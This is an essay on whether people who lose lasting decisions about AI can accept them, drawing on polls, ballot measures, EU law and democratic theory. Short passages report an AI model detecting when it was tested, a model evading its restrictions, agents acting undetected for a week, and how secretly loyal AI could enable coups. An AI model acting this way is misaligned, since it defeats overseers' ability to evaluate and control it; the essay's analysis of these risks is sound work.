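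The European Union's reversal came from elected governments and a parliament. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess claims for benefits. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, explains that amendments in force since July 27 postpone these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. This was an ordinary political defeat for people who wanted the original timetable, because they know who outvoted them and can campaign to bring the dates forward.

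Even so, a temporary delay can have lasting effects. The original act largely exempted high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their makers later changed the design significantly. If the cutoff for that exemption is delayed along with the duties, suppliers have sixteen more months to sell systems that may never have to comply.

Both cases therefore support the "yes" answers in the table's second column, on whether people can change rules and plans. They provide little evidence about the column on effects. A reversal such as recalling a model's published weights would count against the classification, but nobody has done that yet.

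### Who lost, and in what vote?

When a company publishes a model's weights or starts a training run, people who object have not lost a vote. They may comply by doing nothing to stop it, but there is no result for them to accept and no majority taking its turn in power.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 is a clear example. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says the companies would, in Trump's words, "self-police". Congress did not vote on it, and no court can enforce it. The accord can be revised, but the companies it is supposed to restrain can do that more easily than any group of voters can, because they can stop observing it.

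*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) presents a scale for how much of a decision a company or government has handed to a democratic process.

| Level | Who decides |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company alone |
| 1 | The company, after hearing advice from a public process that it started |
| 2 | The public process drafts a decision, which takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it by a procedure fixed beforehand |
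| 3 | The public process, whose decision binds the company |
| 4 | As at level 3, and set events start the process automatically |
| 5 | The public also controls when and how such processes take place |

By this measure the accord seems to be at level 0. Anthropic has tried a process that ranks slightly higher. It asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI system, used the results to train a research model, and later used one of the principles in a model it sold. The participants had influence, but the company decided how to use their answers.

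Losers' consent applies only from about level 3 up, because below that a participant whose principle failed cannot tell whether the other participants or the company rejected it. Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend the top of the scale for everything, since a binding process with badly informed participants could commit a company to a poor decision. They suggest that a process could be binding for a limited period, such as two years, which would keep its decisions revisable.

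### What Americans tell pollsters

The people who lose when companies decide about AI may well be a majority. In late September the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults. Sixty-four percent said AI is developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The other options, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), were "about right", which 27 percent chose, and "too slow", which 8 percent chose. About eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control.

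In an October survey of 2,980 Americans by the University of Southern California, 76 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). The share was 68 percent among Republicans and 73 percent among people who use AI every day. In Georgia, nearly seven in ten of the 1,000 likely voters polled for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution said the US government should do more to regulate the use of AI, rather than leaving companies to regulate themselves.

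The wording probably helped a little. The Georgia question sets government against companies, and 71 percent of the people in the California university's survey did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest on data centres. Neither question mentions what people might have to give up. In a poll for ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57 percent said AI was bad for society, but 50 percent said its effect on them personally was good. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

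None of these questions was about permanence. The closest were two in the ABC poll, in which 62 percent saw a "high risk" of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. Majority support for more regulation also doesn't show whether people think a company should be allowed to publish its model's weights, which many of those who want regulation may never have heard of.

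People can also care about an issue without basing their vote on it. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cites an October poll in which under 1 percent of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called them a "crucial or major factor". The two results are compatible because the first poll made people choose one issue and the second let them rate it. A majority that ranks an issue tenth can easily lose to a few companies that rank it first. Unlike a persistent minority, that majority could win if it cared more.

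In the Associated Press poll, 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, more than trusted either one. These people have little reason to hope that a change of government would lead to better decisions about AI.

### Forty votes out of forty-one

On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on local measures about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 such measures and finds that voters favoured restriction in 40. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that favoured them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where 75 percent voted against a review requirement for large industrial projects, according to KJZZ's *Where voters stand on state ballot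 measures* (2026).

About half the measures were in Ohio. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that 80 percent of voters in Trenton supported a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, and 87 percent in Perry supported financial conditions on developers seeking tax breaks. These results were consistent with earlier polling. In May, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre near them.

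The losers here are the one in five Trenton voters who opposed the ban and the companies that wanted to build. So far they have behaved as Przeworski says losers do when the stakes are moderate. *OpenAI Is Changing Its Tune on Data Centers Following Electoral Wipeout* (Gil, 2026) reports that two days after the vote, OpenAI promised to pay for the electricity and energy infrastructure of future centres that it owns and operates, and to make less use of secrecy agreements with public officials. A company that hopes to win the next vote has a reason to make such offers.

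The winners cannot undo everything they voted against. WVXU expects most centres that have permits or are already under construction to go ahead. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* explains that state law often protects existing approvals from new measures, and that approved sites may become more valuable as new ones become harder to get. Earlier councils therefore bound later voters by issuing permits, without an unamendable clause.

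Some of the winners want to bind later majorities in turn. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use over 100,000 gallons of water a day and, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), only another public vote can lift it. In Ohio, campaigners are collecting signatures to put a ban on large data centres into the state constitution. Both bans could still be revised, the Kansas one by the same kind of majority that passed it.

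These votes reflect objections to living next to a large building more than views about AI. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, researchers describe their national survey from August, which let opponents of data centres explain their view in their own words. Twenty-eight percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent their bills. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Some voters may have used the only vote available to them to object to something larger. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic campaign adviser quoted in Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, heard from people who felt that "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control".

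Attempts to put AI itself to a vote achieved little. In California, Alexander Oldham proposed two ballot measures to create state watchdogs for AI companies. He withdrew them in February, blaming "threats and intimidation" that he attributed mainly to OpenAI, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had asked the state's campaign watchdog to investigate his links to the technology industry. Anthropic opposed the measures too.

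In January, OpenAI joined Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in proposing a California ballot measure to amend the state constitution on chatbots and children. Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) reports that the measure needed 546,651 signatures. It apparently did not reach the voters, since the Cato Institute calls the data-centre measures the closest that AI came to the ballot. Steve Padilla, a state senator who had written a law on the same subject, wanted legislators to handle the issue, partly because the proposal would amend the constitution. If an ordinary law turns out badly, legislators can correct it much more easily than a constitutional amendment.

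Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025) note in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* that hardly any powerful technology has ever gone to a direct vote, and mention electricity, the personal computer and nuclear energy. Nuclear energy is a partial exception, because in 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 percent against starting up a completed reactor at Zwentendorf. The reactor never opened, and the losing side accepted the result even though it had almost half the votes.

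### The case that the public has already decided

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that these choices do have democratic authority. The law generally permits what it does not forbid, and the legislature could ban the publication of weights but has chosen not to. Voters who disagree can replace its members. In 2024 Americans elected a president whose party had promised to repeal existing federal rules on AI. People who wanted stricter rules lost that election, and they can consent to the result as they would to any other.

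The EU's act and Ohio's bans show that governments and voters can restrict AI when enough of them want to. The Knight Institute essay warns against giving up on democratic rules just because they come late and are confused. It argues that democracies usually succeed by muddling through, and that without democratic rules, companies would fill the gap with their own bodies, such as the board that reviews Facebook's decisions about users' posts.

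November's elections give the reply some further support. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, so people who want AI regulated have new representatives after only two years. The Cato Institute expects broad federal rules to meet resistance from the White House, which prefers that companies regulate themselves. Congress can override a president's veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a majority for regulation might have to wait until a new president takes office in January 2029. That wait is normal in a democracy and bearable for most of what AI companies do.

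The reply is much weaker for decisions whose effects nobody can undo. Muddling through requires that people can still correct a mistake when they notice it. In 2029, Congress can change how government offices use AI and what property an AI system may own, but it cannot recall weights that a company published in 2027. When legislators allow an irreversible decision by not acting, its effects are permanent, even if none of them considered the question in time.

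Silence is also weak evidence of a choice when voters and officials don't know what is happening. OpenAI needed a week to discover what its own agents had done in July, so Congress could hardly have had a view on it. Communities found it hard to oppose data centres that officials had agreed to keep secret.

### People with no vote at all

All six companies that signed the White House accord are American, and so were all the people in the polls above, but only about one person in 25 lives in the United States. Published weights can be copied across borders in minutes, and a system that nobody could switch off would be a problem everywhere. People elsewhere are in the position of the Pacific islanders whom Zürn imagined losing their homes because of another country's decision on emissions, except that here even that country's voters may not have made the decision.

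American votes can also move the effects abroad. The Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia, and suggests that opposition at home may encourage such moves. If it does, voters in Ohio will have helped decide how Malaysia uses its electricity. Trump has threatened to penalise American companies that build overseas, and those penalties would also affect Malaysians, whether or not they wanted the investment.

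Foreign governments have some power over AI companies. The EU can set conditions for any company that sells to its 450 million people, and Malaysia can refuse a building permit for a data centre. Ovadya and colleagues think randomly chosen assemblies could represent people across borders, since such assemblies don't depend on an electoral roll, but a company would have to agree to obey one. For now, a Malaysian voter can help vote out a government that approves a data centre, but has no vote on whether a company in California publishes its model's weights or resumes training a model that has evaded its restrictions.

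## Could AI leave losers unable to resist or to return to office?

People who lose a decision about AI can hope to replace the government that made it, as long as governments still leave office when they lose elections. According to Przeworski's 1999 essay, one reason governments leave is that each side can estimate from the vote how it would fare in a fight, provided that people are about equally strong and equally armed. The winners can also judge from the result how much resistance to expect if they take too much or cancel the next election.

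The idea predates Simmel. Przeworski quotes the French mathematician Condorcet, who wrote in 1785 that people adopted majority rule for the sake of peace, which required placing authority where the force was, and not to avoid error. The British politician James Bryce relied on the same idea in 1921 when he reserved the word "democracy" for countries where roughly three-quarters of the inhabitants were qualified citizens, so that the citizens' physical force broadly matched their voting power.

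Przeworski added that vote counts stop indicating who would win a fight once war becomes professional and technical, because military strength then no longer depends on numbers of people. Votes still show what people want and what they might rebel against. Dictators lack this information and need secret police to collect it.

### When the losers can't win a fight

In the worked example, a fight is worth 4 to each of two equally strong parties. If each has an even chance of winning each later election, waiting is worth 4.8 to the loser and holding elections is worth 5.2 to the winner. Suppose AI strengthens the governing party so much that its opponents' chance of winning a fight, q, falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

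Fighting is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to the losers, so they do better by complying if the winner leaves them anything at all. Ending elections by force is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to the winner, and more if the losers give in without a fight.

| Losers' chance in a fight (q) | Value of fighting to the losers | Value of ending elections to the winner | Who prefers force to even elections? |
|---|---|---|---|
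| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| 0.4 | 3 | 5 | Neither |
| 0.3 | 2 | 6 | The winner |
| 0.2 | 1 | 7 | The winner |
| 0.1 | 0 | 8 | The winner |

At about q = 0.38, the winner no longer has a selfish reason to hold elections, though the losers still have more than one chance in three of winning a fight. This can happen without any change in public opinion, even if the losers could still expect to win half of any later elections.

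With q at 0.1, the winner might keep elections that gave it at least 8 out of 10, leaving the losers at most 2. This would happen if, for instance, the winner of each election took 0.9 of the pie and the weaker party won one election in ten. Observers would see regular elections and a losing side that always obeyed. But the weaker party would be complying without consenting, because it had no better choice.

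The example assumes that the advantage belongs to one party. If it belongs to whoever holds office, each party faces the same temptation as soon as it wins.

Losers who saw this coming would have reason to act early. Suppose the parties are still equally strong, but the governing party will gain its advantage before the next election and then take everything. Waiting is worth 0.3 to the losers, their share of the current round, while fighting now is worth 4. As with a permanent share of the pie, conflict is most likely before the change. In practice, though, the advantage might grow through many small purchases, none of which seemed worth fighting over.

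### Soldiers who can refuse

One reply is that professional armies have not ended democracy. Only about one American in 260 is on active military duty, so vote counts have long been a poor guide to who would win a war, yet defeated presidents have left office.

This shows that democracy can last even when election results do not reflect which side has more force. One reason may be that soldiers are also citizens and can refuse orders. In 2024 the party of South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, lost the parliamentary election. That December he declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. One commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. The lawmakers voted against martial law within hours, and Yoon later lost office.

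Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* how AI could weaken this protection. A government that badly harms the people from whom it recruits its soldiers and police risks those forces overthrowing it or standing aside while others do. Individual officers may also refuse an order, for example because they have relatives in the crowd. Automated weapons have no such ties, and would refuse only the orders their designers intended them to refuse.

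*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. At present, anyone who attempts this needs help from many people, some of whom may refuse or warn others. A head of state could reduce that need by having military AI systems built to obey him instead of the law. Someone who helps build such systems could secretly make them loyal to himself. Or a few people in a government or company could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup or develop new weapons.

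Secret loyalties would especially damage Przeworski's bargain, because neither party could estimate its chance of winning a fight. A government might hand over power believing that the army's machines would obey its successor, when they would actually obey an engineer.

No one is known to have carried out a coup with an automated army, and developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably loyal to anyone. Automated forces might protect democracy better than human ones if they refused unlawful orders more consistently than frightened conscripts do. That would depend on who wrote their instructions and who could change them. But the good record of professional armies comes from human soldiers, so it is weak evidence about forces that need very few people.

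Another reply is that powerful people may want elections among themselves. Bidner and colleagues argue that a leader may hold elections to give ambitious insiders less reason to stage a coup. Elections could then continue even if ordinary citizens were powerless. However, their model assumes that insiders have the same opportunities for a coup with or without elections. A leader whose automated guards obey only him has removed most of those opportunities, so he no longer needs to offer his rivals a chance to win an election.

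The reply is more convincing where control of AI is divided, for example among several agencies or companies that could each threaten the leader. Even then, it gives ordinary voters on the losing side little reassurance. In Bidner and colleagues' model, elections can survive without making the government represent voters or share anything with them.

### What facial recognition did to protest in China

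Police can also stop resistance before it grows. Much of the evidence comes from China and concerns facial recognition, which was in use years before today's AI agents. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that local police in Chinese prefectures (administrative areas below the province) bought more facial recognition after protests or other unrest. The technology's effect is therefore hard to measure, because places with frequent unrest also tend to have more of it.

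To deal with this problem, they identified combinations of thunder, rain, visibility and other weather conditions that predicted unrest, and found that such weather had less effect where the police were already well equipped. An increase of one standard deviation in police facial recognition, roughly the typical difference between a prefecture and the average, reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter. The same increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras halved it. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, and neither did AI bought by other local agencies.

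Police forces with the technology also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. Kulveit and colleagues worry about security forces with fewer people, and this is a small step in that direction.

The estimate for facial recognition alone is not very precise, and in two of four versions of the analysis it narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not consider AI the main source of China's political stability.

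*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented in August 2026, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It uses software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compares their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where there were many cameras. Cameras alone discouraged protest only within about 200 metres, and may have moved some protests a little further away. The paper suggests that people avoid protesting in front of cameras, whereas facial recognition lets the police find organisers and stop them beforehand. But the city-level result is a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may also control protest in other ways.

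Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, are more skeptical of such systems. They point out that recorded dissent in China has continued to rise as surveillance has grown. In 2022, protests against COVID lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship and ended in open criticism of the national leadership. People whose employers have not paid them, or whose homes officials have demolished, still have reason to protest. Censors may also draw attention to a popular post by deleting it.

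These findings are compatible, because surveillance can prevent some protests while the total number rises for other reasons. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be suppressing some dissent. Still, the rising total shows that people can act together even under a very large surveillance system.

The lockdown protests are relevant to Fearon's account, in which everyone learns from a cancelled election, at the same moment, that it is time to resist. A crowd that forms this way needs hardly any organising, so finding the organisers in advance does less to stop it. But people may still stay at home if they expect the police to identify them from photographs afterwards.

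Surveillance could also give rulers some of the information that Przeworski thought elections provide. If rulers can use phones and cameras to learn who is angry and about what, they have one less reason to hold elections.

### From China to countries with real elections

China has no opposition party that could win office at the next election, so these studies cannot show how surveillance would affect one. Carrozza and colleagues see the greatest danger in countries between democracy and dictatorship. China built its system over decades on top of a dense network of neighbourhood committees and local police. Governments without such a network can now buy many of the technical parts ready-made, and some of them face opponents who might otherwise defeat them.

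Established democracies use some of the same tools. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, vans with facial recognition in the United Kingdom and a policing platform in China. They found that systems in both democracies and autocracies had features that help authoritarian practices, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to vary greatly with the type of government.

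In some cases, authorities used administrative records for law enforcement or political punishment. In others, operators ignored the procedures meant to keep a human in charge. Security agencies often ran centralised systems without formal oversight. Where many organisations shared a system, it was hard to hold any one of them responsible for misuse.

This comparison shows that a government that wanted to use AI against its opponents could build on existing systems, but not that those systems have weakened any opposition party. Sania and colleagues chose cases with enough public documentation to study, and six cases are too few to show how common the features are. Oppositions in democracies can also usually complain to courts and newspapers, a protection that Chinese protesters lack.

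### States that can do without their citizens

Losers can also resist without weapons by going on strike, refusing to pay taxes or no longer cooperating with officials. A government that depends on their work cannot ignore this for long. In the worked example, such resistance increases what the winner loses by ending elections. Even with q at 0.1, the winner would keep holding evenly matched elections if its loss from a conflict were greater than 3.8 instead of 1.

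Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could take this power away gradually, without a coup. They think states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to look after its citizens or listen to them. They compare such a state to rentier states, which depend on income from oil or other sources besides their citizens' work and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

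In their scenario, elections may continue but decide less. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. The losing side might return to office in the usual way but have little idea how to run the government differently.

*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, repeats the comparison with rentier states. It urges governments to introduce the tax before they lose their incentive to serve their citizens. It also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have spent heavily on their citizens. But those citizens cannot vote their rulers out, so the comparison is more useful as a warning about political power than about poverty.

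A state can become rich from oil and remain democratic, as Norway did. Norway was already an established democracy when companies found the oil, and so are many of the countries that may one day live on AI revenue. The comparison with Saudi Arabia is therefore less alarming for them, although Norway has also always depended on its citizens' work.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could make states less responsive, but they present no measurements of this happening. They acknowledge that workers' share of American national income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. As long as it stays roughly there, governments will need their citizens, and a general strike will still be a serious threat.

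Rich democracies have rarely fallen, but whether wealth will keep protecting them depends on why it does. If it protects them because a fight for power would destroy more in a rich country, the protection may weaken once automated factories and data centres can keep running through a strike. If it protects them through schooling, the protection may last. The historical record cannot settle this, because no country in it had an economy or an army that could run without most of its people.

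### Knowing who won

A government that can influence what voters see may not need force to stay in office. If it would otherwise lose by 49% to 51%, it needs to win over only slightly more than one voter in a hundred. According to Carrozza and colleagues, the Chinese authorities combine automated censorship with control over which stories people see, so many people find it hard to tell reliable information from propaganda.

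Competing parties can often use the same tools of persuasion, so their efforts may partly cancel out. The opposition's chance of returning to office falls if the government decides which tools its rivals may use or what the main platforms show. The size of that drop is unknown, because the Chinese evidence concerns censorship under one-party rule and doesn't measure how many votes such control could move in a competitive election.

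Controlling information can also help a government after it has lost an election, because in Fearon's model citizens act together only when the result is clear to all of them. If forged results and fake recordings of election officials circulate alongside the real ones, many people will be unsure who won. Even those who are sure may doubt that enough others will join them in the streets.

Technology can help the opposition. After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, opposition volunteers collected more than four-fifths of the printed tally sheets and published them online. According to these sheets, their candidate, Edmundo González, had won easily. But Nicolás Maduro, supported by the army, still began another term in January 2025.

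AI could make this kind of checking faster and help small groups search government contracts or spot suspicious results. But publishing the true result removes a ruler only if it changes what other people do. In Venezuela it did not change what the generals did, and an automated army would have fewer people to persuade.

### Tools that the next government inherits

A government that may lose the next election has a reason to limit its own surveillance powers, because its opponents would inherit them. Carrozza and colleagues note that a facial recognition network is difficult to remove once officials have connected it to national identity databases, whoever is in power. A party that does not want its rivals to have such a network might therefore decide not to build one, or might accept strict rules on its use.

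This restraint works only on a government that intends to leave office if it loses, because a party planning to end elections has no successor to worry about. When a government rejects limits that would protect it in opposition, its opponents may reasonably suspect that it does not expect to be in opposition again. They could be wrong, since governments also reject such limits because they are worried about crime or in a hurry. But even a mistaken suspicion makes waiting for the next election less attractive to them.

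## What could make a lasting AI decision acceptable to those who lose?

A government that expects to lose office has a selfish reason to limit the powers it passes on, but a majority that expects to stay in office needs another reason, such as wanting its opponents to accept the decision willingly. Such a majority can start by identifying which premise of the argument for accepting defeat its decision makes false. For most lasting AI decisions, it is premise 3, that a later majority can change what today's majority decides. Some also make premise 2 false, that the losers have a real chance of being in that later majority. When a company decides alone, premise 1, that everyone's vote counts equally, is already false, and a trial period or an expiry date won't fix that unless voters or their representatives control it.

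### Effects that people can still undo

Staged deployment means giving an AI system to a few users or offices first, and to more only if it meets stated conditions. It restores premise 3 if there is also a condition for withdrawing the system and withdrawal would still work.

*Coordinated Pausing* sets out a scheme of this kind for AI developers. They test their models, pause if they find dangerous capabilities, and resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. In the loosest version, only public pressure makes developers pause. In others, they agree to pause together or accept the findings of a shared auditor, and in the strictest version the law requires both the tests and the pause. The loosest version offers opponents the least, because the company that wants to release the model also judges whether the thresholds have been met.

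A developer can withdraw a model only if it has not published the weights. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls and then restored access, according to Fortune (2026). The suspension could not undo what customers had already done with the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting a government agency block or withdraw dangerous models, The Decoder reports.

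A condition for withdrawing an AI system is useful only if someone can tell whether it has been met. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they could not judge whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In such a case, a promise to withdraw a model "if it proves unsafe" gives opponents little protection. A condition based on mistakes in a public service would be easier to check, because those mistakes are easier to count.

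Withdrawing AI from a public service also requires people who can take over. They have to keep handling real cases without AI, since the Polish doctors seem to have lost some of their skill while still working in the same clinics. Someone also has to update the old software whenever the law changes.

Slowing the development of new models does not remove this need. Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the most advanced models. An office could therefore become dependent on existing models even while developers delay new ones.

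### Rules that come up for another vote

Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years, so that each generation could make its own. In the 1789 letter that Hohnerlein cites, he argued that the power to repeal laws is not equivalent to an expiry date, because so many obstacles stand in the way of passing any new law.

A simple calculation supports him. A US federal law normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose each is as likely to side with a law's opponents as with its supporters, independently of the others. The opponents need all three to repeal the law, so they have a one-in-eight chance. If the law expires unless renewed, its supporters need all three to renew it, so the opponents have a seven-in-eight chance of being rid of it. In practice one party often controls several of these institutions, which narrows the gap.

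An expiry date therefore restores premise 3 and also gives the losers an advantage in the second vote. A majority that finds this unfair could offer compulsory review instead. The law stays in force, but the legislature has to vote on it by a fixed date, so the government cannot avoid the subject.

A review must also be able to affect the decision. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework under which a US government centre would have to evaluate the most advanced models before release. The centre could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so a government could make the review fail just by understaffing the centre.

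The date of the next vote matters as much as the right to hold it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on states regulating AI. Amodei objected that AI could change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. The Senate removed the ban 99 to 1. Had it become law, it would have expired on its own, but perhaps too late to matter. By then, an office that had switched to AI might have few people left who knew the old procedure.

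Some decisions can't be reversed by a review, however early it is scheduled. Suppose a legislature allows companies to publish model weights for two years, and the opponents then win the vote on renewal. They can stop further releases, but they can't undo the earlier ones, because once a model has been downloaded, copies will remain in circulation.

Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a democratic decision could bind a company until a stated event occurs, such as a model passing a particular benchmark. This suits AI, whose rate of progress is hard to predict, because the next vote comes sooner if progress is faster.

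### A 55 to 45 vote on benefit claims

Suppose a state assembly votes 55 to 45 to let an AI system decide disability benefit claims, which 200 caseworkers decide now.

In the first version, the assembly does this in one permanent step. It dismisses the caseworkers, shuts down their software and signs a long contract with a supplier. Two years later the opponents gain six seats and repeal the law by 51 to 49. But people will still be claiming benefits, and recruiting and training new caseworkers would take perhaps three years. The new majority will probably have to keep using the AI system in the meantime, and may lose the following election before the replacement is ready.

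In the second version, the same 55 members approve a two-year trial. The AI system decides half the claims, chosen at random, and the caseworkers decide the rest. The law requires the system's removal if an independent panel overturns clearly more of its decisions than of the caseworkers'. It also ends the trial after the next election unless the new assembly votes to continue.

| What the 45 can hope for | One permanent step | Two-year trial |
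|---|---|---|
| Changing members' minds | They need six more votes to repeal the law | They need five, since a tie ends the trial |
| Proving the system worse | Hard, with no caseworkers to compare it with | Possible, and enough to end the trial without a vote |
| Getting the old service back | Only by rebuilding it over several years | Yes, as soon as the caseworkers can take on the other half |
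| If they lose again | Better appeals or a different supplier | The same, after a test they helped to design |

The trial is more expensive. Suppose keeping the caseworkers for two years costs an extra 40 million dollars, while rebuilding the service later would cost 120 million. In money alone, the trial is worth it only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the assembly will want to go back. A majority that thinks the chance is much lower would be paying mainly for its opponents' consent.

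The 55 may complain that they have to win twice. But they get half of what they want immediately, and they lose it only if the system does worse or they no longer have a majority. Their complaint would be stronger if the assembly kept ordering new trials after good results. If the assembly renews the law and then dismisses the caseworkers, the 45 lose for good, but they will have had a chance to prevent it.

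A trial helps some losers more than others. Some of the 45 may think that a machine should never judge a disabled person's claim, however accurate it is, and no result will satisfy them. Others may represent a persistent minority that will lose the second vote too. For them the trial restores premise 3 but not premise 2. The condition for withdrawal helps them more than the second vote does, because they don't need a majority to benefit from it.

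### Safeguards can be repealed too

People who want fewer safeguards can also use the freedom to change rules. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had changed its safety rules in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them, according to Rodriguez.

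The public had no vote on either change, but elected governments also remove safeguards. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the order's supporters lost through the ordinary democratic process.

Restoring a safeguard does not always restore what it protected. If a ban on publishing model weights is lifted and later reinstated, any weights that companies published in the meantime stay public. Companies that lose the vote on such a ban can still publish after its repeal, though they will have lost sales and their users will have gone without the model.

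This difference is a reason to put expiry dates on permissions and compulsory reviews on safeguards. When permission to use an AI system expires, the old arrangement returns, but when a safeguard expires, there may be nothing to replace it. With the three institutions in the earlier example, the safeguard would have only a one-in-eight chance of being renewed. Treating permissions and safeguards differently is not neutral between the two sides, so it is easiest to justify where the harm would be permanent and the burden of the safeguard would be temporary.

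Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough* (2026). But Congress could repeal the ban like any other ordinary law, so people who lost the vote on it would still have a chance to build such systems later.

### Buying time

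A society can still postpone a decision that nobody can make reversible. In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to set the pace of AI development deliberately. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

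The letter's signers wanted to make a slowdown possible, which would keep a choice open for later majorities, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They turned to the government because, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) puts it, no lab can risk slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Jason Wolfe, a signer from OpenAI, said that democratic processes should decide the pace, and that this would require companies to disclose much more about how they train and use their models. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised the letter for understating the danger.

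In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown, though not a halt to training, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make their models safer. He also wrote that society must have a say and needs time for public debate.

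Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia resisted, according to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026). Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering.

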